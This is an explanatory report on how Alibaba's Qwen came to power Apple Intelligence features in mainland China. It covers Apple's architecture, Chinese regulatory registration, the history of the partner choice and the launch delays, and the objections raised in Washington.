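# Alibaba's Qwen in Apple Intelligence in China

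## What Apple Intelligence is, and why it needed a Chinese partner

On 31 October 2026 Apple and Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, announced that Alibaba's AI model Qwen would become available inside Apple Intelligence on iPhones in mainland China. Developers could test the integration from 4 November, and Alibaba promised a public release in December with the iOS 27.3 update, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026). Apple's own notice on its Chinese press site confirmed the test date and the arrival of some Apple Intelligence features, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026).

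Apple Intelligence ("Apple 智能" in China) is the set of AI features in the operating systems of Apple's phones, tablets and computers. The best known is Writing Tools, which rewrites, proofreads and summarizes text almost anywhere a user can type. Others summarize emails and notifications, remove unwanted objects from photos, or help the voice assistant Siri understand users who stumble over their words. Apple (2024) announced the features on 10 June 2024 in *Introducing Apple Intelligence* and released the first of them on 28 October with iOS 18.1.

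That launch covered most regions of the world, although people usually describe it as American. Apple (2024) said on the day that the features worked in those regions on an iPhone 15 Pro or any iPhone 16, provided both the phone and Siri were set to US English. iPhone owners in the European Union had to wait until April 2025, and those in mainland China were still waiting in the autumn of 2026.

### Where a request goes

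Apple's design has three levels. A small model runs on the phone's chip, and a larger one runs on servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. The third level is ChatGPT, an outside chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, which the user can choose to call. Apple presented all three in June 2024, released the first two in October, and added ChatGPT on 11 December with iOS 18.2.

Apple splits the work mostly because of model size. A phone has limited memory and battery, so the model on it has to be small. The on-device model in the generation Apple introduced in 2025 has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to the company's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). A model that size can fix grammar, but it can't do everything Apple wanted to offer, and it has little room for general knowledge.

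When someone taps Proofread in Writing Tools, the on-device model marks errors and suggests corrections, and the text never leaves the device. Apple doesn't show users which features run on the device and which use its servers, but Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, worked it out by watching which features on a Mac running macOS 15.4 contacted those servers. Proofreading, rewriting, changes of tone and image generation all ran locally.

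If the same person taps Summarize, the page goes to Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out the steps:

- The phone obtains a short list of available servers and checks the certificate of each one. It also checks that the server is running software that Apple has published in a public log, and refuses to send anything to a server that fails.
- The phone encrypts the text so that only those servers can open it. A one-time credential shows that the request comes from a legitimate device without giving the owner's identity.
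- The package travels through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
- One server decrypts the text, runs the larger model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

Apple says its staff can never see the text, even while the server is processing it. This is a stronger promise than cloud services usually make, and it requires an elaborate system because the usual solution, end-to-end encryption, won't work when a model has to read the text to summarize it. The operating system chooses between the on-device model and Private Cloud Compute in the background, and Dittmar and colleagues found no setting to restrict a device to local models.

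Compose, the part of Writing Tools that writes first drafts, sends the user's request to ChatGPT. Siri can do the same with questions that call for broad knowledge, and so can Visual Intelligence, the feature for asking about whatever the camera sees. The link to ChatGPT is optional, and under the design Apple described in June 2024, Siri asks before it sends OpenAI a question, document or photo. According to Apple (2024), when people use ChatGPT without an account, OpenAI does not store their requests or train on them, and Apple obscures their IP addresses. If they sign in with a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's ordinary data policies apply instead.

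Apple treats its own servers as an extension of the phone but keeps ChatGPT separate from the rest of the system, behind a switch and a request for permission. Apple can therefore replace it with another chatbot in China without rebuilding the underlying system. The October 2026 announcement fits that reading closely. Qwen is to appear in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, the same places ChatGPT appears outside China, and users again decide whether to turn it on.

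The American version has since changed. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* disclosed that Apple had built its newest models with the technology behind Gemini, Google's model family, and that the most demanding requests would run in Google's data centres under the same privacy rules. Apple presented a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, the same month. The three levels remain, but two of them now rely partly on Google's work, which makes the American version harder to bring to China than the 2024 version.

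### Alibaba and Qwen

Alibaba became known for online shopping but has since reorganized itself around AI. In February 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's "primary objective" was now artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*). Qwen (千问, formerly 通义千问) is the name of both its family of models and its chatbot app. The models range from ones small enough for a phone or laptop to one with 2.4 trillion parameters.

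Much of Qwen's reputation abroad comes from its open-weight models. Alibaba publishes their trained parameters, so anyone can download the models, run them on their own machines and adapt them. Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight model family in the world, according to a Bloomberg story published in Ukrainian as *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

Not every Qwen model is open, though, and Alibaba has changed its policy several times. It opened the entire Qwen3 series in April 2025. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* recounts that it kept its top models closed from late 2025, but it still released others, including a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in February 2026 (Alibaba, 2026). In August it moved back towards opening its top models. Quartz (2026) reported that it planned to open Qwen3.8-Max, then its flagship, within about a week of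 launch, which would be its first open release on that scale. Then on 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but given the closed models of the previous winter, it looks more like a return to earlier practice than a new policy. Alibaba says that smaller, downloadable Qwen4 models will follow soon, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

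Qwen is near the top among Chinese models, though probably not first, and clearly behind the best American ones. The order changes from month to month, so any ranking needs a date. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into a single index. In late October the leading American models scored between 55 and 58 on it, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 46. Qwen4-Max scored 43 on its launch day, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). This was well above two other prominent Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which both scored 32 according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

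Alibaba's own charts show a similar pattern beyond the headline result. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 48.5, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

Ordinary users see less of a gap. On Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the Chinese models scored close together in the week of 16 to 22 November. Kimi K3 was 22nd overall with 1488 points and Qwen3.8-Max was 26th with 1484, a difference within the margin of error, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes may be a better guide than coding tests to how well a model handles what people ask a phone, though they measure taste as much as ability.

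None of this explains why Apple picked Alibaba, which had publicly confirmed the Apple link by mid-July 2026, before either Qwen3.8-Max or Qwen4-Max came out. The flagship's scores show how strong Alibaba is as a developer, but they may be a poor guide to the answers iPhone users will get, since Xinhua's report of the October announcement does not specify which Qwen model will provide them.

### What kept the American version out

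Apple (2026) included Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, in the list of supported languages it published in June, so language was not the obstacle. Apple also warned there that some features may not be available in every region.

One obstacle was that ChatGPT is unavailable in mainland China. OpenAI does not offer it there, and the state's internet filtering blocks it, so Siri could not consult it as it does in the American software. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Apple Intelligence ran without ChatGPT everywhere for its first six weeks. Apple could have released the on-device features in China in 2024 without the third level.

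The larger obstacle was registration. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. The rules cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or laboratory develops or uses without offering them to the public. Providers must keep prohibited content out of the output and use lawfully obtained training data. Services that can influence public opinion, which in practice include general-purpose chatbots and assistants, must also undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator.

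Registration (备案) means that the CAC has examined a service and added it to a public list, so the company may offer it to the public. Registration applies to the service, so a model that runs entirely on a phone needs it too. According to Techlicious, the lack of registration is why Apple Intelligence never launched in China while it spread elsewhere.

The Measures set no condition about the nationality of whoever trained a model, though many accounts go further and state that Chinese law rules out foreign models altogether. Techlicious says that services in China must run on models and infrastructure from locally licensed companies, and 9to5Mac says the law "only permits partnering with a Chinese AI company". Two articles of the Measures do concern foreigners. Under Article 20, if a service reaching China from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC has the relevant organizations take technical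 steps against it, which in practice can mean blocking it. Article 23 requires foreign-invested services to follow the existing laws on foreign investment. Both articles would be odd in a law that already banned foreign services outright.

No article of the Measures excludes foreign companies, but that doesn't give them a right to registration, because the CAC has wide discretion over what it approves. Chinese companies account for nearly all the services it has registered since 2023, which is presumably why people often say the rules exclude foreign companies. Someone advising Apple in 2024 could reasonably have told it to find a Chinese partner.

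The best evidence against a flat ban is that the CAC registered Apple Intelligence itself in July 2026. According to TechNode (2026), it was one of seven on-device smartphone services registered, alongside those of the Chinese phone makers Huawei and OPPO. Apple's own wording also suggests there was no flat ban. When it presented the new Siri in June, it said the product was absent from China because of regulatory requirements it was still working through (Quartz, 2026), and a company doesn't usually describe a prohibition that way.

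The CAC approved a version that Apple had prepared for China, which has its own model arrangements and uses Qwen in place of ChatGPT. The public record doesn't show whether the regulator would have accepted the American version, which now includes Google's technology. The need for a partner is clearest at the third level, where Apple needed a chatbot that people in China could reach and that could lawfully serve them. For the on-device features, the written law allowed Apple to apply with its own model.

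## How Apple chose Alibaba, and why the launch slipped, 2024 to spring 2026

Apple started looking for a Chinese partner before it had announced Apple Intelligence. In March 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had held initial talks with Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, about using its generative AI in devices sold in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple in Talks to Use Baidu AI in Chinese iPhones, WSJ Says* (2024). Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, was one of more than 40 models the Chinese regulator had approved by then. None came from a foreign company, though it wasn't known whether any had applied, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Considers Adding Baidu's GenAI to Devices in China*.

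By June the Journal had reported that Apple had also talked to Alibaba and Baichuan AI, a Beijing startup. It also reported that Apple had explored getting approval for its own model but found that regulators were unlikely to grant it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seeks AI Partner for Apple Intelligence in China* (2024).

In November a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" if they brought their own models, but that approval would be "simple and straightforward" if they used a Chinese model the CAC had already vetted (MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024)). Apple was apparently still undecided, since two of the newspaper's sources said it was considering its own models, as 9to5Mac noted. It was also talking to Baidu, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Samik Chatterjee,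 an analyst at JP Morgan, warned that the launch could slip "well into the second half of 2025" or later unless Apple took on several Chinese partners.

### What went wrong with Baidu

Apple's work with Baidu went furthest. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that engineers from both companies were racing to adapt Baidu's models for a launch in 2025 but had run into trouble. One person with direct knowledge of the project said the models struggled to understand prompts and to answer accurately in situations common among iPhone users (The Information's *Apple Hits Snags Adapting Baidu's AI Models for China Users*). According to 9to5Mac, Apple was paying Baidu a fee for Ernie 4.0, then Baidu's most advanced model, and covering the cost of adapting it.

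The Information gave restaurant recommendations as an example. Baidu's model based its suggestions on its training data, while Apple wanted suggestions tailored to the user, according to AppleInsider's *Apple is struggling to make Apple Intelligence comply with China's demands*.

Apple and Baidu also disagreed about data. Baidu wanted to save and analyse what iPhone users asked, but Apple's privacy policies don't allow anyone to collect it, as Reuters relayed in *Apple facing hurdles in adapting Baidu AI models for China*. This looks harder to resolve than the weakness of Baidu's model, which Baidu could improve. Apple could hardly give way on data without abandoning a promise it makes to its customers everywhere else.

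Even so, when The Information returned to the story in February 2025, it attributed the change of partner to quality. Apple had picked Baidu as its main partner in 2024, but Baidu's progress fell short of Apple's standards, according to a Reuters summary in Business Recorder's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring AI features for iPhones*. These claims all come from unnamed people. Baidu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the setbacks.

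Apple seems to have chosen Alibaba as its lead partner without dropping Baidu altogether. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Baidu would handle Visual Intelligence and search, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*. In July 2026 an unnamed source said the Chinese features would still draw on models from both companies (MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Cleared to Launch in China* (2026)).

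### Why Alibaba, and what Joe Tsai confirmed

With Baidu in difficulty, Apple looked for other partners. On 19 December 2024 Reuters, citing three unnamed sources, reported that Apple was in very early talks with ByteDance and with Tencent, the owner of WeChat (Business Standard's *Apple in talks with Tencent, ByteDance to roll out AI features* (2024)). On 11 February 2025 The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge of the decision, reported that Apple had started working with Alibaba and that the two companies had already submitted their features to the CAC (The Information's *Apple Partners With Alibaba to Develop AI Features for iPhone Users in China*).

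Caixin's *Apple, Alibaba Join Forces to Bring AI to iPhones in China* (2025) soon confirmed the partnership, citing people familiar with the matter. According to MacDailyNews' *China's Alibaba surges on news of Apple Intelligence partnership*, a person familiar with the matter also told the Wall Street Journal about the submission and said the review could take months. This may have been the same person who talked to The Information.

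The reports give different reasons for the choice:

- The Information said Apple was partly drawn by Alibaba's records of what people buy and how they pay, which could help it train models and tailor its services.
- The same report said Apple had considered DeepSeek, whose models were then attracting worldwide attention, but judged that its team lacked the staff and experience to support a large customer.
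- People close to the deal told the South China Morning Post that Apple valued the strength of Qwen (Zhou, in *Alibaba pairs with Apple to develop AI features for China iPhones*). Alibaba owns that newspaper, and this is the explanation Alibaba would most like people to believe.

The quarrel with Baidu was over new data from iPhone users, whereas Alibaba already held shopping records on its own customers. Those records could in principle help with the personal recommendations that Baidu's model reportedly did badly, though it is unclear whether Apple ever planned to use them that way. The point about DeepSeek is easier to believe, because Apple needs a supplier that can support a very large number of users, and Alibaba runs one of China's biggest cloud businesses.

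The first on-the-record confirmation came on 13 February 2025, when Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that Apple had talked to a number of Chinese companies and "in the end they chose to do business with us". He added, "They want to use our AI to power their phones" (Gulf Business' *Chinese iPhones*). The Financial Times also quoted him as saying Apple had been "very selective", according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Chair Confirms Apple AI Partnership in China*.

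Tsai said that Apple had considered several companies and picked Alibaba, and that the deal concerned AI for phones. In the remarks that news organizations quoted, he did not name Qwen, list any features, give a date, mention the CAC or explain Apple's reasons. Later accounts often credit him with more. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*, for instance, cites him as confirming a deal for Qwen specifically. Alibaba did not clearly name Qwen until July 2026, when it told Reuters that the model would power text and image features on Apple's devices in China.

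Only Alibaba spoke publicly about the partnership in February 2025. Apple did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it that week. In June, Reuters wrote that the two companies had "announced a deal" in February, in a story The Standard carried as *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war*.

### Signs of a launch that didn't come

People began guessing at a launch date as soon as the deal became known. Apple had a developer conference in Shanghai on 25 March 2025, and Zhou reported speculation that the features might be live by then. Apple added Simplified Chinese to Apple Intelligence that spring with iOS 18.4, but only for users outside mainland China.

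A rumour in May moved the expected launch to iOS 18.6. Apple released the first test version of that update on 16 June. AppleInsider found no sign that the features were working in China, but thought they might still arrive with the finished update, partly because of something Alibaba had done on 16 June.

**Qwen3 for MLX.** On 16 June 2025 Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in a format for MLX, Apple's framework for running and training AI models on the chips in its own devices. Qwen's post that day listed four levels of precision, 4-bit, 6-bit, 8-bit and BF16 (LatestLY's *Alibaba's Qwen Launches Qwen3 AI Models in MLX Format* (2025)). Precision is the number of bits used to store each of a model's parameters, and BF16 uses 16. A model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 gigabytes of memory in BF16, which is all an iPhone 16 has, but only about 2 gigabytes at 4-bit. Rounding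 the parameters that coarsely can make the model's answers worse.

MLX is open-source, and anyone can publish a model for it without an agreement with Apple, so the release was not evidence of one. People upload new MLX models every day, as an Apple engineer explained in Apple's introductory video on the software. AppleInsider nevertheless took the release as a signal that the Chinese launch was near, and BGR announced in a headline that Apple Intelligence would launch in China with the new model.

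The link to MLX wasn't new either. Willison (2025) noted in *Qwen 3 offers a case study in how to effectively release a model* that Qwen3 already worked with MLX when it came out in April, and that programmers had begun adding support more than a month earlier. Alibaba counted 32 models in the June release, which matches the eight April sizes in four precisions each, so the release apparently repackaged the April models.

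Alibaba also presented the release as a service to developers who wanted to run models on Apple hardware. The account of it in Alibaba Cloud's article on Qwen3 describes similar work for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek, and doesn't mention Apple Intelligence. A developer could put one of these models in an app on a Chinese iPhone without changing Siri or Writing Tools.

In November 2025 a feedback form for Apple Intelligence appeared on Apple's website. It required a phone number starting with +86, China's country code, so Apple evidently meant it for people in China, not Chinese speakers elsewhere. Users could comment on features including Writing Tools, photo clean-up, notification summaries and suggested replies. Apple soon removed the form, according to iphonewalle's *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form*, a copy of a MacRumors report.

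The form is better evidence than the MLX release because it came from Apple. It suggests that Apple was preparing to support Chinese customers and knew roughly which features they would get. But a company can prepare a form long before it has permission to launch, and the test versions of iOS at the time contained no sign of the Chinese features.

In the early hours of 31 March 2026, Apple accidentally activated Apple Intelligence on some iPhones in mainland China. Users found a new "Apple Intelligence and Siri" settings menu, and some downloaded the models and tried live translation, photo clean-up, writing tools and custom emoji. Apple withdrew the features after about three hours, according to CnTechPost's *Apple pulls AI features in China hours after surprise midnight launch* (2026). People who had already downloaded the models lost access too.

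Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, quickly said that Apple Intelligence had gone live in China by mistake. He argued that Apple wouldn't launch AI there without an announcement or in the middle of the night. He also noted that the software used Google's reverse image search, although China blocks Google (MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026)). Apple confirmed the error the same day, telling China Daily that a bug had briefly opened access to AI models normally available only in other regions (Ma (2026), in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*).

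Users posted screenshots that don't fit Apple's account. In them, the assistant said it was based on Baidu's ERNIE when asked what model it used (City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026)). This is weak evidence because chatbots are often wrong about their own identity, and the Google search suggests otherwise. The bug may still have exposed a mixture of foreign and Chinese parts.

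If Apple's explanation is right, the incident revealed little about how close the Chinese version was to launching, because people mostly saw the foreign version running on Chinese phones. Gurman said that the Chinese launch had been "ready to go for months" and lacked only approval (eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn't Supposed to)*). But he couldn't have learned that from three hours of screenshots, so the claim's reliability depends on his sources.

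You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, told reporters that even an unintended release might count as offering an unapproved service and expose Apple to penalties, according to The Next Web. The CAC still registered the service 99 days later.

### The length of the delay

The CAC registered Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026 and announced the decision a week later, according to Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026). The table counts time from the American launch and from Tsai's statement. Apple and Alibaba gave only the month for the public release, so the last column covers 1 to 31 December.

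| Starting point | To registration, 8 July 2026 | To planned release, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US launch, 28 October 2024 | 618 days (just over 20 months) | 764 to 794 days (25 to 26 months) |
| Tsai's statement, 13 February 2025 | 510 days (nearly 17 months) | 656 to 686 days (about 22 months) |

Apple's search for a partner took more than ten months, but it began before the American launch, and only 108 days passed between that launch and Tsai's statement. The search therefore accounts for a small part of the time Chinese customers waited after Americans had the features. The 510 days between Tsai's statement and registration made up about two thirds of the wait, so a good explanation of the delay has to account for them.

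### Explanations for the delay

The best documented explanation for the delay is that Apple was waiting for approval from the CAC. In March 2026, Apple told China Daily that China had a regulatory process for AI models and that the company was engaged in it. It told another Chinese outlet that the timing depended on approval. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had said in Shanghai the previous October that the company was working to bring the features to China, but he gave no date.

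It is less certain how long the CAC spent on the application. If The Information's source was right, Apple and Alibaba had filed by 11 February 2025, and registration took about 17 months. But neither company has published a filing date, and the Financial Times later reported that multiple products were submitted during 2025, so the version the CAC registered may not be the one it first received. The regulator could have left a finished application waiting, or the companies could have spent much of the time revising it. Gurman's claim that the software had been ready for months suggests that the application was waiting on the regulator, at least for the winter of 2025 to 2026.

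Seventeen months also seems inconsistent with the "simple and straightforward" approval that the CAC official had promised for vetted Chinese models. Apple may not have taken that route. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support (AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026)). If that model was part of the application, Apple had chosen the slow route the official warned about. This is only an inference, since Reuters didn't report when Apple trained or submitted the model.

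The trade war drew the most attention as an explanation for the delay. In early June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the applications had stalled at the CAC, and two people familiar with the matter blamed growing uncertainty between China and the United States. The timing was plausible, since American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent that April before a 90-day pause, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.6 Apple Intelligence Launch in China Delayed by U.S.-China Trade Tensions*. Yang (2025) reported in *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* that US officials were also scrutinizing the Alibaba deal.

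But nobody has confirmed the connection. Apple and Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters couldn't reach the CAC. Some retellings also claimed more than the original report. Christoffel's *China is forcing Apple Intelligence delays as trade war leverage* described the hold-up as a bargaining tool, but the Financial Times passage it quotes says only that the applications were stuck and that people blamed geopolitics. That could equally mean that officials were nervous about approving a prominent American product at a bad moment.

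Later events suggest that the trade war was not the main cause of the delay. The two governments had reached a tariff truce by late November 2025, but registration came more than seven months after that. If the tariff dispute had been holding up the application, I would have expected a decision sooner. Politics may still have played a part, since tensions over AI continued. I think the report is credible for the summer of 2025 but doesn't explain the whole delay well.

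Reuters gave a more ordinary reason in August 2026, reporting that the launch slipped while Apple adapted its features to Chinese regulations. It cited no source for this, and Apple hasn't described the work. One concrete sign of it is that Apple needed a substitute for Google's image search, which Wallstreetcn still listed among the problems to solve after registration. Training a separate model would also have taken time.

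This explanation overlaps with the first, because Apple was adapting the features partly to satisfy the CAC. It is harder to reconcile with Gurman's claim that everything was ready, unless he meant the main features and not every service they relied on. But it helps account for the final wait of at least 146 days between registration and the planned release, which a missing registration can't explain. MacRumors had expected a launch within a few months of approval, in line with Apple's usual autumn updates, but iOS 27 came out without the Chinese features, which Apple scheduled for iOS 27.3.

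## Objections in Washington, 2025 and 2026

Apple also faced questions in the United States while it waited for approval in Beijing. Most of what is known about them comes from one New York Times (2025) article, published on 17 May 2025, which ABS News Service's *Apple Turns to Alibaba China for AI* (2025) reproduces. Three unnamed people told the newspaper that officials from the White House and the House Select Committee on China had raised the Alibaba deal directly with Apple's senior executives and lobbyists.

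The officials wanted to know the terms of the deal, what data Apple would share with Alibaba, and whether Apple would make any legal commitments to Chinese regulators. Apple met the House committee in March. Two of the people said its executives couldn't answer most of the questions.

Apple may not have had the answers yet, because the Chinese application was still pending. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, called it "extremely disturbing" that Apple had not been transparent about the agreement. Apple, Alibaba and the White House did not comment to the newspaper. If Apple later answered the questions in private, nobody has made the answers public.

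The question about legal commitments arose because congressional officials were alarmed that Apple had asked Chinese regulators to approve the partnership. They feared that Apple might make concessions or sign something that put it under Chinese law. Apple's business in China was already subject to Chinese law, but registering an AI service brought new duties concerning what the service could tell people.

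Officials had some reason to think pressure would work. In 2022 Apple dropped a plan to buy memory chips from the Chinese manufacturer Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) after members of Congress objected. But Apple could buy memory elsewhere, while it had no American chatbot to offer in mainland China. The New York Times judged that dropping Alibaba would hurt Apple far more than dropping YMTC had, in a market that brought in almost a fifth of its sales.

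### The arguments over data, competition and censorship

The most concrete objection was that the partnership could, in Krishnamoorthi's words, "help Alibaba collect data to refine its models". A chatbot's developer can use records of what people ask, and which answers they reject, to find where the model fails and to train the next one. In May 2025, neither company had published terms that ruled out Alibaba collecting data for this purpose.

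Alibaba has since promised not to train its models on users' requests or Qwen's answers, according to Xinhua. This would resolve much of the objection if Alibaba keeps the promise, but officials in Washington have no obvious way to check. The promise also doesn't cover what Alibaba's engineers learn from running a service to Apple's standards. That experience is hard to measure, and it is unclear how much of it is new to Alibaba, which already runs a large cloud business.

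Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected to the deal even apart from concerns about data. He told The New York Times that the United States was in an AI race with China and that "we just don't want American companies helping Chinese companies run faster". He argued that Apple would have a motive to help because a better Qwen would make iPhones easier to sell in China. The promise about training doesn't resolve this objection, since Alibaba gains users and prestige either way.

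It is unclear how much the deal helps Alibaba, since Qwen was already a leading model family with its own app. Advanced chips would probably do more for Alibaba's next model than a place in Siri. Early in 2026 the US Commerce Department drew up conditions for selling Nvidia's AI chips to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance supplied edits and feedback through Nvidia. A congressional committee disclosed this in December, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report.

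American officials also feared that the deal would widen the reach of chatbots that censor their answers. Discussing American companies that use Chinese models, a State Department spokesperson later told CNBC, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, that such models "censor dissent" and reflect the Communist Party's ideology. Those companies' customers could have had an American model instead, but in mainland China the realistic alternative to Qwen is another chatbot under the same censorship rules.

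The deal therefore exposes few people to censorship they would otherwise escape. But it makes Apple a participant in that censorship, because Apple is building the link to a censored service into its own operating system. Krishnamoorthi accused the company of turning "a blind eye to the fundamental rights of its Chinese iPhone users". This is a serious charge about Apple's conduct, but it has less to do with American security than the other objections do.

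Apple has not publicly answered these arguments, but others have defended the deal. Richard Kramer, an analyst at Arete Research, told The New York Times that iPhone owners in China could download AI apps without any partnership. They would have a clumsier experience than owners of rival phones, and Apple would have a harder time selling its phones. On this view, blocking the deal would reduce an American company's sales and deny Alibaba little, because the same people could install the Qwen app. Some help also went from Alibaba to Apple, if Reuters was right that Alibaba supported Apple in training its own model for China.

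### Alibaba on the Pentagon's list

The fourth objection was that anything Alibaba gained might reach the Chinese military. Krishnamoorthi called the company a "poster child" for military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. By May 2025, Defense Department and intelligence officials were examining Alibaba's ties to China's army and Communist Party. The administration had also discussed putting Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies on a list that would bar them from doing business with American firms.

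A year later the Pentagon did list Alibaba, but on a list with much weaker effects. Section 1260H of the defence authorization act for 2021 requires the department to identify "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The main dates are:

- **February 2026.** The Pentagon briefly published an updated list that included Alibaba, then withdrew it. Caixin's *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Nio to Chinese Military-Linked List* (2026) counts two such retractions before the final version.
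- **8 June 2026.** The Pentagon released the final list, with Alibaba and Baidu on it. It had added 65 entities since January 2025, of which 48 were subsidiaries of companies already listed, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).
- **23 June 2026.** Alibaba sued the Defense Department in a federal court in California.
- **30 June 2026.** A ban on direct Pentagon contracts with listed companies took effect. A ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*.

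Alibaba argued in its suit that the designation had "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon had not followed a fair process, Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*. Alibaba also said it was losing backers in the United States. The company maintains that its business is commercial and has no connection with the military, according to Dang (2026) in *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*, published in the newspaper Alibaba owns.

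The listing is an official finding, but the criteria are broad. Tang explains that Congress wanted the list to cover companies the military directly controls and those the Pentagon believes have contributed to China's defence industry. Its 188 entries range from state-owned arms makers to the robotics company Unitree. Alibaba's inclusion therefore doesn't establish that it has given the army Qwen or anything learned from Apple's customers.

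Alibaba won a ruling on a side issue in October, when a federal judge held that the government can't deny companies Pentagon contracts merely because they use lobbying firms that also work for Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). Alibaba had dropped dozens of lobbyists after the listing. The ruling made it easier for the company to hire lobbyists in Washington but did not take it off the list.

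The legal effect on Apple is small. The contract bans restrict what the Pentagon may buy, and don't stop Apple from working with Alibaba or paying it. Apple could have a problem after June 2027 if it sold the Pentagon a product that included an Alibaba service. That looks unlikely, because Qwen is for people who bought their iPhone in China, or whose location and Apple Account are both set to China. The listing of Baidu, which reportedly supplies other parts of the Chinese features, has the same limits.

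Fortune (2026) noted that the Pentagon list carries few immediate legal consequences. Its political effect could be larger. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, called the designations "a warning to American businesses", according to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026). ABC News' *Congressional committee on China asks Wizards and Capitals owner to cut ties* (2026) reports that in July he wrote to the owner of Washington's professional basketball and ice hockey teams, asking him to cut ties with Alibaba.

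On 29 July, two weeks after the Chinese regulator announced the registration of Apple Intelligence, seven senators from both parties wrote to Tim Cook. They urged Apple not to use memory chips from YMTC or ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), citing, among other reasons, that both companies were on the 1260H list. Alibaba was also on the list, but the letter does not mention Alibaba or Qwen (Office of Senator Schumer, 2026).

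Some of the senators' arguments against CXMT would also apply to Alibaba. They expected Apple to start using CXMT's chips in devices sold outside China before long, and argued that CXMT would gain revenue and reputation wherever Apple sold the phones. But they were also defending new memory factories in Indiana, Idaho, New York and Virginia. No American chatbot maker stood to lose Apple's business in mainland China, which may be why the software deal attracted less attention.

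### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American AI models. The six were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

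Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely distill their own models, and the technique isn't illegal in itself. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

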